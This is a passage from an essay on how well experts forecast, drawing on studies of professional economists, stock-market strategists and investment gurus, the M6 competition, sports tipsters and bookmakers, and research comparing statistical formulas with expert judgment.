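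Don Moore and a colleague analysed 16,559 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). They treated the highest probability an economist gave to any range as her confidence, and counted her as correct if the outcome fell in that range. Suppose she gives 20% to inflation of 2.0–2.4%, 55% to 2.5–2.9% and 25% to 3.0–3.4%. Her confidence is 55%, and if inflation turns out to be 3.1% she is wrong.

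On average, the economists were 53% confident in the range they thought most likely, and they were correct 23% of the time. That hit rate is respectable with so many ranges to choose from, but their confidence was 30 points too high. An economist who knew her own record would have put about 23% on her favourite range and spread the rest more widely. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that even when forecasters put 100% on a single range, they were right only about two-thirds of the time. Tetlock's political experts did slightly better, with 73% of their "sure things" happening.

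Moore and his colleague guarded against chance findings by exploring one half of the data and checking the results on the other. They found little sign of optimism, because the forecasts missed in both directions. More experienced forecasters were right more often, but they were also more confident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy remained. However, the 16,559 forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, because they concern a few hundred outcomes at most. Dozens of economists forecast the same figure, several times as the year approaches.

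Averaging forecasts partly cancels out errors in opposite directions. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (2026), Weitz and three colleagues at the Atlanta Fed compared the professionals' growth forecasts with those of company finance chiefs, whose ranges for stock returns are far too narrow. The finance chiefs disagreed with one another about three times as much as the professionals did, and their individual errors were larger, but their consensus was about as accurate. Doubling the number of finance chiefs cut the consensus error by about 11%, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Much of the error is therefore shared, and adding more forecasters cannot remove it.

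### Too sure about next year, too cautious about this one

Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed and two co-authors tested the same survey in a different way, using forecasts of growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. Del Negro describes the method in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. The researchers used the whole spread of each economist's probabilities to calculate the size of error she expected, then divided the actual squared error by the expected one. The ratio should average one, and a higher figure means overconfidence.

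For forecasts made one to two years ahead, the ratio was between two and four. Because the errors are squared, a ratio of four means that actual errors were typically twice as large as the forecaster expected. If she thought she had a 68% chance of being within one point, her true chance was about 38%, or about 52% with a ratio of two.

For forecasts made less than a year ahead, the ratio fell below one, so economists were more accurate than they thought. This may be because they do not narrow their ranges enough as official figures come in. By the autumn, those figures already cover half the year.

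The evidence of long-range overconfidence is stronger for growth than for inflation. The growth ratio was clearly above one only for forecasts made more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the margin of error included one at every horizon, so those forecasts could have been well calibrated. The general pattern held when Del Negro and his co-authors left out the pandemic, but the degree of long-range overconfidence depended on which years they included.

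Del Negro's finding of caution in short-term forecasts is hard to reconcile with the 30-point gap in the Berkeley study. However, the Berkeley averages combine short- and long-term forecasts and include the 1970s, when inflation was unusually erratic. The Berkeley method also uses only the range an economist thinks most likely, while Del Negro's counts the unlikely ranges too. If an economist puts too much probability on her favourite range and a little too much on very unlikely ones, she will be overconfident by the Berkeley method but can look cautious by Del Negro's.

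The economists also differed greatly in how uncertain they were. Some consistently expected errors in their growth forecasts of less than one point, and others of more than two. Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024) finds that changes in stated uncertainty match changes in accuracy for forecasts less than a year ahead, but not for longer ones. When the pandemic struck in 2020, average uncertainty about the next year's growth doubled. Uncertainty about inflation did not rise dramatically between 2020 and 2022, although most forecasters were sharply raising their inflation forecasts.

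## The record of market strategists and investment pundits

Stock-market forecasts can be checked against an index's closing price, so they are as easy to score as economists' numerical forecasts. They are harder to get right because share prices, like prices in prediction markets, already reflect what many informed people know.

### Cowles and the random forecasters

Alfred Cowles, an American businessman, began collecting market forecasts at the end of 1927. *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1933) covered 45 organizations. Sixteen financial services and 20 fire insurance companies had picked individual shares, and 24 financial publications had predicted the direction of the whole market; several organizations did both. Cowles also scored 26 years of editorials by William Peter Hamilton of *The Wall Street Journal*.

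The financial services' recommendations, about 7,500 between January 1928 and July 1932, did worse than the average share by 1.43% a year, according to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*. The Irrelevant Investor, a blog that quotes the paper, reports that the 24 publications trailed the average of random forecasts by 4% a year. In 1931, when the Dow Jones index lost about half its value, they made 16 bullish forecasts and three bearish ones.

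Cowles tested whether luck could explain why some forecasters beat the market. He dealt playing cards to create random portfolios, as Indexology Blog's *Eighty One Years Later* (2013) describes, and compared the publications with 24 imaginary forecasters who made their calls at random. He found no evidence of skill. If 24 people each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, the probability is about four in five that at least one of them will beat it four years running by luck alone.

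Cowles's test of Hamilton was flawed because it compared returns without allowing for risk, as Dimanid and Veloce point out in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*. An investor who holds cash part of the time may earn a little less than the market while taking much less risk, which could be a worthwhile trade-off. Cowles later followed 11 of the forecasters for longer, seven of them for fifteen and a half years. In 1944 he accepted that one, whom he did not name, had a record too good to attribute to chance.

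### Year-end targets

Every December, strategists at banks and brokerages publish targets for where the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, will end the following year. According to *Wall Street Is Bullish on '26. Assume It's Wrong* (Levin, 2025), a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, the consensus target had missed by double digits for eight years in a row before 2025.

That is less damning than it sounds, because a simple rule that adds 8% to last year's close did almost as badly. CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades* (2026), a scorecard from an American investment research firm, treats 8% as the normal yearly rise.

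| Year | Change in the S&P 500 | Miss by a forecast of +8% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | +19% | 11 |
| 2018 | −6% | 14 |
| 2019 | +29% | 21 |
| 2020 | +16% | 8 |
| 2021 | +27% | 19 |
| 2022 | −19% | 27 |
| 2023 | +24% | 16 |
| 2024 | +23% | 15 |

The rule missed by double digits in seven of the eight years, and by 17 points on average. Errors of that size come mostly from the market's own swings, so anyone who publishes a single number is likely to make them. Still, strategists with research departments might be expected to do better than a rule that uses no research. CXO Advisory examined the forecasts that *Business Week* used to collect every year and concluded that investors should not expect the typical expert to beat an extrapolation of the long-term trend.

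Strategists have also failed to warn of crashes. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, cite calculations by the Bloomberg columnist Nir Kaissar for 1999 to 2016. The average target was too high by 26% a year from 2000 to 2002, and by 64% in 2008. Kaissar also found a correlation of 0.76 between the average target and the index's final level, but this is weak evidence of skill. Strategists start from the current price, as the "no change" rule does, and any forecast made that way will follow the index up and down over the years.

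In 2025 the consensus came close. The average target of 6,614 implied a 9% gain from the date of the forecast, and the index was about three percentage points ahead of that when Levin wrote. A forecast of 8% would have been nearly as accurate.

Strategists predicted an average gain of 11% for 2026. Their targets ran from 7,000 to 8,100, the narrowest spread since at least 2018. How accurate the average forecast looks has depended on the date. When the index reached a record of 7,818 on 6 October (Ro, 2026, *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market*), it was up about 14% for the year, and the consensus looked slightly too cautious. By 20 November it had dropped to around 6,900, losing nearly all of that gain. It closed at 7,297 on 4 December, which *US MARKET CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) describes as a 5.6% rebound. It was then up about 7% for the year, four percentage points below the consensus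 and one below the 8% rule.

A strategist who is always bullish or always bearish will be right in some periods and wrong in others as the market changes direction. Peter Berezin of BCA Research, whose target was not in the survey, had predicted 5,280 for 2026 because he expected enthusiasm for AI to collapse. He had also been the most bearish strategist in 2025. John Stoltzfus of Oppenheimer had the highest target in the survey, 8,100. He had been correctly bullish for three years, but his target for 2022 was 39% too high.

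The S&P 500 targets for 2027 are bolder, averaging 8,591 across 11 brokerages, or 17% above the last close before the tally, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Major brokerages see S&P 500 index extending gains in 2027* (2026). One chief investment officer expects 10,000, according to Ma's *Stock market correction?* (2026).

Levin read the tight cluster of targets for 2026 as dangerous complacency. But forecasters with no special insight should give similar best guesses, near the average rise, so clustering alone is not a fault. The danger is that a client will see targets between 7,000 and 8,100 and assume that the index will probably end up in that range. Most strategists publish no range or probability with their target, so nobody can check whether they know how large their errors are likely to be.

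### Ranges that were a third of the right width

In surveys by Ben-David and colleagues, finance chiefs gave a return so low that there was a one-in-ten chance the market would do worse, and one so high that there was a one-in-ten chance it would do better. The market's actual return fell inside these 80% ranges only 36% of the time.

The finance chiefs failed almost entirely because their ranges were too narrow, about a third as wide as past returns would justify. If returns follow a bell curve with the historical spread, a range that narrow, centred on the average return, would contain the result about 35% of the time, which matches the finance chiefs' record. Their best guesses may have been reasonable, but they underestimated how far the market could move in a year, and only 3.4% of them gave a range wide enough to match the historical spread. Even in the calmest quarters, the return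 fell inside the ranges only 59% of the time. When markets were turbulent, the finance chiefs lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough.

Forecasting the stock market is not a finance chief's job, and the 5% to 8% who answered the poll may be unrepresentative. But Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Deaves, Lüders and Schröder, which found that German market professionals were also miscalibrated and grew more overconfident after successful forecasts. A study of Japanese executives over 50 years gave similar results.

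Finance chiefs who gave narrow forecast ranges for the market also gave narrow ones for their own companies' projects, where they had inside knowledge. Their companies invested and borrowed more, although Ben-David and colleagues could not establish that overprecision was the cause.

### Grading vague calls

Many pundits say only that investors should be "cautious" or that a correction is coming, without giving a number or a range. CXO Advisory graded such calls, collecting 6,582 forecasts of the US stock market made between 1998 and 2012 by 68 experts whom it called gurus.

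Its rules had a large effect on the grades:

- It threw out forecasts that were too vague to grade, and those that depended on something other than share prices.
- If a guru gave no date, it used the interval between the guru's commentaries, so a weekly columnist's call covered the next week.
- A bullish call had to beat the market's normal rise, which is about 4% over six months. If the index rose only 1%, the call was wrong.
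- A forecast that was partly right and partly wrong counted once as each.

The 6,582 forecasts that CXO graded were right 47% of the time. Only eight gurus reached 60%, and five of those had made fewer than 55 forecasts. A coin toss is a poor baseline for these scores, because mixed calls pull every score towards 50% and the chance of a bullish call being right depends on the period. CXO also warns that a guru who repeats the same view every week has not made a new forecast each time, so the total overstates the evidence.

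The firm's newer scorecard has a better baseline. Of 1,222 calls made since 2022, 42% were right by 2 December 2026. Always predicting that stocks would rise, on the same dates and under the same rules, would have been right 62% of the time. Of the 21 gurus with enough calls to earn a grade, only Ed Yardeni did better, with 36 of 51 calls right (71%). A forecaster with a true success rate of 62% would do at least that well on 51 calls about one time in eight, and Yardeni is the best of 21, so his lead could easily be luck.

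The gurus' low average comes from their mix of bullish and bearish calls. Since 2022, bullish calls have succeeded 62% of the time and bearish ones 23%, and slightly over half of the graded gurus' calls were not bullish. That mix alone produces a score of about 41%, so their timing of bullish calls seems to have added nothing. John Hussman and Jeremy Grantham, who were almost never bullish, were right less than a fifth of the time. A long fall in the market would raise their grades even if their judgment did not improve.

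Bailey and colleagues regraded the older forecasts, giving more weight to specific forecasts and to those that looked further ahead. Forecasts for more than nine months ahead got full weight, and those for less than a month ahead, or with no date, got a quarter of that. Vague statements, such as that the market would be volatile in the next few days, got half the weight of specific ones, such as that it would have a correction. A program assigned the weights by searching for keywords like "soon". About 84% of the forecasts counted as specific, but two-thirds were short-term or undated.

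The new weights lowered the scores of 62% of the gurus and raised those of the rest. LeCompte notes in *Guru Re-grades* that the average guru moved 4.6 places in the ranking. John Buckingham rose from 11th to first, and his score from 59% to 79%, based on only 17 forecasts. The choice of weights is subjective, so a ranking this sensitive to them is a poor way to choose an adviser. The finding that most gurus did no better than chance is more reliable, because it holds under both methods.

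### Naming next year's shock

Banks and consultancies also publish outlooks that describe the main risks of the coming year. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 of these from 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and the IMF, and a second researcher scored each one independently. Only 16%, about 22, named the event that went on to move markets, and only three calls explained how it would affect a portfolio. Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama, complains that the outlooks give no odds, set no deadlines and cannot be proved wrong.

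Mouynes runs a geopolitical advisory firm, so she competes with some of the institutions she graded and has a commercial interest in the result. It is also hard to say whether 16% is poor without knowing how often an ordinary newspaper reader's list would have included the event that moved markets. Somebody has to choose that event afterwards, and the biggest shocks are often those few people expected, so even an excellent forecaster might name only a minority of them. But an outlook that lists ten risks has ten chances to be right.

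Mouynes's point about selective memory is stronger. Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer, became famous online for predicting the war between the US and Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Mouynes says Jiang has made hundreds of predictions, most of them unresolved or wrong.

### The M6 competition

Gurus choose what to predict and when, which makes them hard to compare. The M6 competition avoided this problem by giving every entrant the same questions. It ran for twelve rounds of four weeks, from March 2022 to early 2023, with $300,000 in prizes (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). The organizers chose 50 S&P 500 stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a share.

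In each round, teams estimated the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the 100 assets, from lowest to highest. The scoring resembled the Brier score, but gave a larger penalty for probability placed further from the correct fifth. Teams then chose a portfolio, which the organizers judged by its return relative to its volatility. The baseline forecast gave every fifth a 20% chance, and the baseline portfolio held all 100 assets in equal amounts.

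Of the 163 teams that competed from the start, 38 (23%) beat the equal-chances forecast and 47 (29%) beat the equal portfolio. Only three beat the equal-chances forecast in all twelve rounds, and none beat the equal portfolio in all twelve.

Most teams scored worse than they would have by giving each asset a 20% chance of finishing in each fifth. Doing worse than equal chances is a sign of overconfidence, as it was for Tetlock's hedgehogs. The equal-chances forecast scores 0.16, where lower is better, while a team that knows nothing about an asset but is certain it will finish in the top fifth will score 0.40 on average.

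Eleven teams (6.7%) beat both the forecasting and investment baselines. If forecasting well were unrelated to investing well, the expected share would also be 6.7% (23.3% of 28.8%). Makridakis and colleagues likewise found no clear connection between forecasting and investment performance. Stanek (2024) adds in *M6 Investment Challenge* that the investment results are compatible with every team having had the same expected performance. The winners may therefore have been lucky, as Cowles's best forecasters may have been.

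Not all entrants were experts. About 60% were independent researchers, consultants or data scientists, and only a quarter worked in industry. Of the 163 teams, 39 submitted forecasts only once, and the organizers reused those forecasts for the whole year. The competition lasted only a year, and Makridakis and colleagues do not claim that it proves or disproves that markets are efficient.

### Losing to the index

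According to Mouynes, nine in ten funds that picked large US shares did worse than the S&P 500 over the 15 years to 2025. Their managers were not necessarily ignorant, since they lost mostly to other well-informed professionals. All investors together own the whole market, so however clever they are, their average return equals the market's before costs and must be lower after fees.

Knowing a great deal about companies does not help forecasters predict prices if other investors know it too, or if something else moves the market. In December 2025, Levin wrote that profits were growing by about 12%, and that the index could rise by double digits if this continued. By December 2026, analysts expected profits for the year to have grown by about 34%, according to Ro, yet the index was up only about 7%. Strategists at Société Générale blamed higher bond yields, a stronger dollar and more expensive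 oil. An analyst who foresaw that profit growth, which was hard to predict, could still have published a bad target for the index.

Losing to the index shows that a forecaster's knowledge was not worth paying for as a guide to trading. It may also show overconfidence, since anyone who doubts their advantage can buy the index cheaply instead of trying to beat it. Both conclusions require a long record, because a good investor can trail the index for years through bad luck.

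An investor's advantage can also disappear. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, did far better than the S&P 500 from 1965 to 2002, but about the same as the index from 2003 to 2022. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that this was partly because other investors learned and imitated his methods.

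## The record of sports tipsters

Sports tipsters face the same difficulty as market strategists, because betting odds, like share prices, already reflect what many informed people know. But a tipster can forecast hundreds of matches in a football season, and each result is final within a couple of hours of kick-off. Singleton, Reade and Brown (2019) add in *Going with your Gut* that news about a match, such as an injury, is free and spreads widely, and that forecasts rarely affect the result.

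### Betting odds as a baseline

If a bookmaker offers odds of 2.00 on a home win, 4.00 on a draw and 3.33 on an away win, a successful £1 bet pays back £2, £4 or £3.33. Dividing 1 by each of these odds gives probabilities of 50%, 25% and 30%, which add up to 105% because the bookmaker builds in a profit margin. Researchers usually divide each probability by this total, which makes the chance of a home win about 48%.

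The probabilities implied by bookmakers' odds are very well calibrated. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) found that the share of football matches ending in a home win, a draw or an away win rose almost exactly in step with these probabilities. The actual frequencies were about 3.5 percentage points below the unadjusted probabilities, which is the bookmakers' margin.

Matches can be hard to predict even with good calibration. *Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football* (2020) puts the bookmakers' success rate at about 67% in American football but only 54% in football. Football is harder to predict partly because about a quarter of matches end in a draw, and it is hard to tell which ones. In the English matches covered by eightyfivepoints' *How are Lawrenson and Merson beating the market?* (2017), a post on a football statistics blog,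 the bookmakers never made a draw the most likely result.

A tipster who wants to be right as often as possible should almost never tip a draw. If half of all matches end in home wins and a quarter in draws, a tipster who always picks the home side will be right 50% of the time. One who tips home wins, draws and away wins as often as they occur, but cannot tell one match from another, will be right only about 38% of the time.

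### Newspaper tipsters

*Forecasting sport* (Forrest and Simmons, 2000) studied journalists who tipped football results in British newspapers. *Evaluating Strange Forecasts* (Reade, Singleton and Brown, 2020) reports that these journalists beat random picks but did worse than always choosing the home side. Forrest and Simmons also found that public facts, such as recent results and league positions, could have improved the tips. Most of the tipsters seemed to rely on information already contained in one another's forecasts, so a bettor learned little more from reading several of them than from reading one.

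Combining the tips with other forecasts gave mixed results. Kendall, who reviews forecasting research on his blog, writes that adding them to a statistical model did not improve it. But Brown and Reade (2018) report in *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds* that the tips improved forecasts based on betting odds, even though the tipsters did poorly on their own.

Martin Spann and Bernd Skiera's 2009 study of the German football league shows where newspaper tipsters went wrong. Kendall reports its results for 678 matches between 1999 and 2002. Always picking the home side was right 50.9% of the time and picking at random 38.0%. The table compares the tipsters with bookmakers' odds and a prediction market. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

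| Forecaster | All 678 matches | The 380 matches on which all three agreed | The other 298 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 54.3% | 57.1% | 50.7% |
| Bookmakers' odds | 53.7% | 57.1% | 49.3% |
| Newspaper tipsters | 42.6% | 57.1% | 24.2% |

The tipsters' whole deficit came from the matches on which the three forecasts differed. In those matches they were right less than a quarter of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three possible results at random. Their reasons for tipping against the favourite did not help them predict results.

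Betting on the tips would have lost 0.2% before the bookmakers' fees, while betting on every home side would have returned 12.4%. This is evidence against the defence that tipsters were looking for generous odds rather than likely winners, because tips chosen that way should have made money.

Tipsters in Australian football did somewhat better. Amor and Griffiths (2003), in *Modelling the Behaviour and Performance of Australian Football Tipsters*, assessed five Melbourne newspaper tipsters and found that most met simple standards of performance. But none fully used the available public information, and only two seemed to have relevant information that a statistical model did not include.

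An earlier contest in Melbourne pitted experts against a computer and celebrities. *Computer and Human Tipping of AFL Football* describes a program that used only the teams' names, the ground and past results, and did not take account of injuries or the weather. In 1991 it picked 70.3% of winners. Two of the 12 entries on the *Sun* newspaper's expert panel beat it, as did one of the nine celebrity entries. The experts averaged 67.0%, no better than the celebrities' 67.2%.

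The program's lead over the average expert was small, at about five over 165 matches. Luck alone typically moves a tipster's total by about six over that many matches. In 1997 the program beat only about a quarter of the expert tipsters.

Loyalty explains some of the human errors. Some tipsters were least accurate about their own team, even though they knew it best. All but one of the celebrities tipped their team to win between five and nine more games than it did, and Lou Richards, one of the experts, also tipped too many wins for Collingwood, the team he supported.

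### Experts, systems and the line in American football

The largest comparison, from American football, is by Song, Boulier and Stekler (2007), who collected about 31,000 predictions for the 2000 and 2001 National Football League seasons from 70 experts, mostly sports journalists and commentators, and 32 statistical systems. Stekler, Sendor and Verlander (2009), in *Issues in Sports Forecasting*, report that both the experts and the systems picked the winner about 62% of the time, while the betting market's favourite won 66%.

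The experts were right 62% of the time, only slightly better than always picking the home team, which was right about 61% of the time in the late 1990s. The sports editor of *The New York Times* was right 60% of the time between 1994 and 2000.

Most bets on American football are about the margin of victory. If the bookmakers' line makes a team the favourite by six points, a bet on that team pays off only if the team wins by more than six. The experts' predictions against the line were right 50% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. That was not good enough to make money. Stekler (2007), in *Sports Forecasting*, explains that a bettor risks $11 to win $10 and so must be right 52.4% of the time to break even.

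Experts who can pick winners but not beat the line do know something about football, but the line already reflects it.

Stekler and colleagues stress that the experts did as well as the statistical systems, which goes against the common belief that models beat judgment. Tetlock, by contrast, found that statistical models forecast much better than political experts. However, the systems' accuracy varied less than the experts', so a fan who picked a system at random was less likely to choose a bad one.

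### Knowledge, confidence and second thoughts

Most tips are single picks without a probability, so they cannot show whether the tipster was overconfident. Reade and colleagues point out that it would be unfair to score a pundit's pick as if he were 100% certain of it.

In an experiment that measured confidence, Andersson, Ekman and Edman (2003, *Forecasting the fast and frugal way*) asked about 250 people to predict the first round of the 2002 football World Cup. The experts, who were sports journalists, coaches and keen fans, were no more accurate than people who knew little about football. They were also overconfident and overestimated how well they had done, while the novices tended to underestimate themselves. Experts said they had analysed a lot of information, whereas novices said they had mostly gone by whether they recognised a team. A simple rule that followed the world rankings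 beat most participants in both groups. Extra information made novices more confident but no more accurate, a pattern that psychologists have also found among racetrack handicappers.

The study's 250 participants all forecast the same matches, so its evidence is weaker than their number might suggest. Stekler and colleagues doubt that the participants were real experts. Other studies have reached different results, including one cited by Brown and Reade in which experts beat laypeople, partly because the laypeople relied on recognising names.

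Players of an online game who predicted exact football scores did not benefit from changing their forecasts. Singleton and colleagues followed 150 of them through all 380 matches of the English Premier League's 2017–18 season, a total of 57,000 forecasts. Players could change a forecast until kick-off but changed only about 6% of them. The researchers excluded likely typing errors, which left 3,582 changed forecasts. In these cases, the final forecast was right 7.7% of the time, while the first would have been right 9.2% of the time.

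The comparison is fair because it uses two forecasts by the same person for the same match, so weak players or unpredictable matches cannot explain the gap. Most changes came within about a minute of the first forecast, so few players can have learned anything new in between. When players changed the number of goals, they usually changed it too much, especially when they added goals.

The harm was small, about 54 fewer correct scores across the season. Changing the predicted winner, or changing a win to a draw, did no harm, as the new result was right 37% of the time and the old one 35%. These players were enthusiasts rather than professionals, but their results show that revising a forecast does not always improve it, even when revising is optional.

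### Odds-setters

Bookmakers are also experts, and they do much better. Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005), in *Odd-setters as forecasters*, compared published odds with a detailed statistical model on nearly 10,000 English football matches from 1998 to 2003. The model used data from 15 earlier seasons and accounted for factors such as attendance and whether a team was still in the FA Cup. It outperformed the odds in the first seasons of the study period, but by the end the odds were more accurate.

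Kendall notes that adding the odds to the model improved its forecasts, so the odds contained information that the model lacked. The model also contained information missing from the odds. Betting at random would have lost about 12%, roughly the bookmakers' margin, but betting on whichever result the model rated the best value would have lost only 0.2%.

In the same sport, then, newspaper columnists did worse than a rule of always picking the home side, while odds-setters matched a complex model. Forrest and colleagues suggest that money explains the difference. Competition among bookmakers was growing during those five years, so careless odds were becoming more expensive, whereas a columnist loses nothing by being wrong. The timing fits, but the evidence covers only one period, and the odds could have improved for other reasons, such as better data or software.

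Odds-setters have other advantages. They put a probability on every result, so they never have to choose between predicting a realistic number of draws and achieving a high success rate. They may also use their own statistical models, in which case the odds are not purely human judgment. In many sports, they also learn from their customers' bets. In American football and basketball, for example, the line moves as people bet, and the closing line predicts the margin of victory better than the opening line.

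That last advantage does not explain the English results. According to Stekler and colleagues, football bookmakers at the time set their odds at the start of the week and did not change them. Bettors could not correct a price before the match, so the odds-setters deserve most of the credit for the accuracy of the odds.

### Television pundits and amateur crowds

Some pundits have respectable records too. Mark Lawrenson and Paul Merson, both former professional footballers, published score predictions for the BBC and Sky Sports respectively. Reade and colleagues checked their predictions for the 760 Premier League matches of the 2016–17 and 2017–18 seasons. Merson predicted the right result 55% of the time and Lawrenson 54%, while a statistical model that always chose the likeliest result scored 54%. Always picking the home team would have been right 47% of the time. Lawrenson's exact-score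 predictions also contained information that was missing from both the model and the bookmakers' odds.

A longer record is slightly less favourable. The blog eightyfivepoints (2016) found that Lawrenson was right in 938 of 1,856 matches over five seasons, or 51%, while always predicting a home win would have been right 44% of the time. The blog's 2017 comparison with the odds found that the pundits were right 52% of the time, while the bookmakers' favourite won 54% of the time.

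Someone who bet £1 on each of Lawrenson's predictions would have made £105 over those five seasons. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because luck alone would typically move the total by about £50 in either direction. *Not feeling the buzz* (2023) also warns that simulated betting profits are a poor measure of accuracy, because they can come from betting with the one bookmaker whose odds are unusually generous, or from errors in the data.

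Amateurs can also add information as a group. Brown and Reade collected 1.79 million tips by 4,995 randomly chosen members of Oddsportal, a website that compares bookmakers' odds and ranks its tipsters by how much money their tips would have made. Over 68,339 events with at least two tips, betting on the home team, or the first-named player, whenever most of the tipsters backed it would have returned 1.3%. Betting on everything would have lost 2.3%.

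This result is unlikely to be luck, which would move the average return over that many bets by only about 0.4 percentage points. Brown and Reade also used the average odds rather than the best available, so their profit does not depend on a single bookmaker offering unusually high odds. The advantage was small, however, as an outcome that most tipsters backed was only about 1.8 percentage points more likely than the odds implied.

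Selecting tipsters by experience or past returns did not clearly improve on following the whole crowd. Following the more experienced half of the tipsters on each event returned 0.8%, and following those with better past returns yielded 1.1%. This is evidence against the usual advice to find a tipster with a good record, at least for amateur tipsters.

Brown and Reade suggest that the ranking may help the crowd. Tipsters can't rise in it by repeating the odds, so they have to bet on what they know and others don't. This makes individual tips erratic, but averaging cancels many of the errors, as it did for Tetlock's hedgehogs. Newspaper tipsters mostly relied on one another, so averaging their tips combined less independent information.

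### Tipsters paid by the bet

Many tipsters now publish on social media, and bookmakers pay them. Makinde, Onasanya and Adelakun (2026), in *The Statistical Profitability of Social Media Sports Betting Influencers*, tracked 5,467 bets that three Nigerian influencers posted before the matches began, from July 2023 to August 2025. The influencers, who had 4.7 million followers combined, won about 10% of the bets and lost 25% of the $4.8 million staked. A follower who put the same amount on every tip would have lost 38%.

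Much of that loss came from the kind of bet they promoted. About half of the tips offered odds between 10 and 100, which usually means combining several matches into one bet that pays only if every prediction is right. The bookmaker takes its margin, about 7% on average, on each match. Five matches at odds of 2 make a combined bet at odds of 32, on which someone picking at random would lose about 30%. Tips with odds below 10 lost about 10%, and those above 100 lost 74%. The influencers showed no sign of skill, but a follower would have lost heavily on such bets even with average luck and judgment.

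The influencers have little financial reason to recommend better bets. Stake.com, the bookmaker in the study, publishes standard terms that pay about $1.50 for every $1,000 that referred customers bet, whether they win or lose. That rate alone probably does not explain the influencers' wealth. Their followers would have had to bet about $800 million for the commissions to cover losses of $1.2 million, so the three influencers may have had better terms, other income or stakes that somebody else paid for.

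Followers also see a flattering record. Makinde and colleagues cite Houghton and Moss's 2023 study of betting tips on Twitter, in which only about 20% of the "expert" picks won. The accounts publicised roughly 20% of their wins and fewer than 2% of their losses. For every 100 tips, followers would therefore see about four wins and fewer than two losses, an apparent success rate above 70%.

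## First explanation: experts combine evidence inconsistently and trust their judgment too much

The newspaper tipsters in the German football study knew which team was playing at home, but they would have done better by always picking that team. According to the judgment explanation, people are good at finding relevant facts but go wrong when they turn those facts into a forecast.

### Formulas against clinicians

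The case for this explanation began in clinical psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl's short book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of making predictions from a file of facts about a patient or student. An expert can read the file and form an impression, or a formula can combine the same facts in the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 comparisons of the two, and the formula almost always did at least as well as the expert.

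Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%. Meehl put the experts' share at no more than 5% in a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

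In roughly half of the studies, experts and formulas performed about equally well, so the evidence does not show that experts are usually much worse. But when they perform equally well, the formula is still preferable because it costs almost nothing to run. The studies also concern predictions about individual people, not elections or inflation, so the argument needs further support before it applies to pundits.

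### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that experts know what to look for but are poor at combining the information. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded predicted survival once a statistical model combined them.

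Researchers can build a formula that imitates an expert's judgment. They give her many cases described by the same measured facts, record her predictions, and use regression to find the weights on those facts that best reproduce them. For 26 of 29 clinical psychologists, the formula told neurosis from psychosis more accurately than the psychologist it imitated. Formulas built the same way for University of Illinois students predicted other students' grades more accurately than every student they imitated.

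This is odd, because everything in the formula came from the expert. Psychologists explain it with the lens-model equation, named after Egon Brunswik's picture of a judge who sees the outcome only through a "lens" of imperfect clues. The equation breaks the expert's accuracy into four parts:

*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

All the terms are correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

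- *r* is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between her predictions and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ is predictability: how closely the best possible weighting of the facts follows the outcome.
- *G* is matching: how closely the formula fitted to the expert agrees with the best one.
- *R*ₛ is consistency: how closely the expert sticks to her own formula.
- *C* is extra insight: whether her departures from her formula anticipate what the best formula misses.

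Suppose predictability is 0.6, matching is 0.9 and consistency is 0.7, and the expert has no extra insight. Her accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.38. A formula fitted to her judgments uses the same weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. Correcting the weights as well would raise accuracy only to 0.6. Most of her lost accuracy therefore comes from treating similar cases differently.

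The expert may depart from her formula because she is responding to something it leaves out. To do as well as the formula in this example, she would need an extra insight of about 0.28, so her departures would have to be right fairly often.

### Equal weights

Dawes's own results suggest that experts' weights reflect less skill than the equation might imply. He and a colleague compared judges with formulas fitted to their judgments and with two cruder kinds of formula. Both cruder kinds put the facts on a common scale and gave each the correct sign, so that better test scores predicted better grades. One kind used random weights and the other used equal weights. The table shows how strongly the predictions of the judges and of each kind of formula correlated with the outcome.

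| Prediction | Judges | Formula fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

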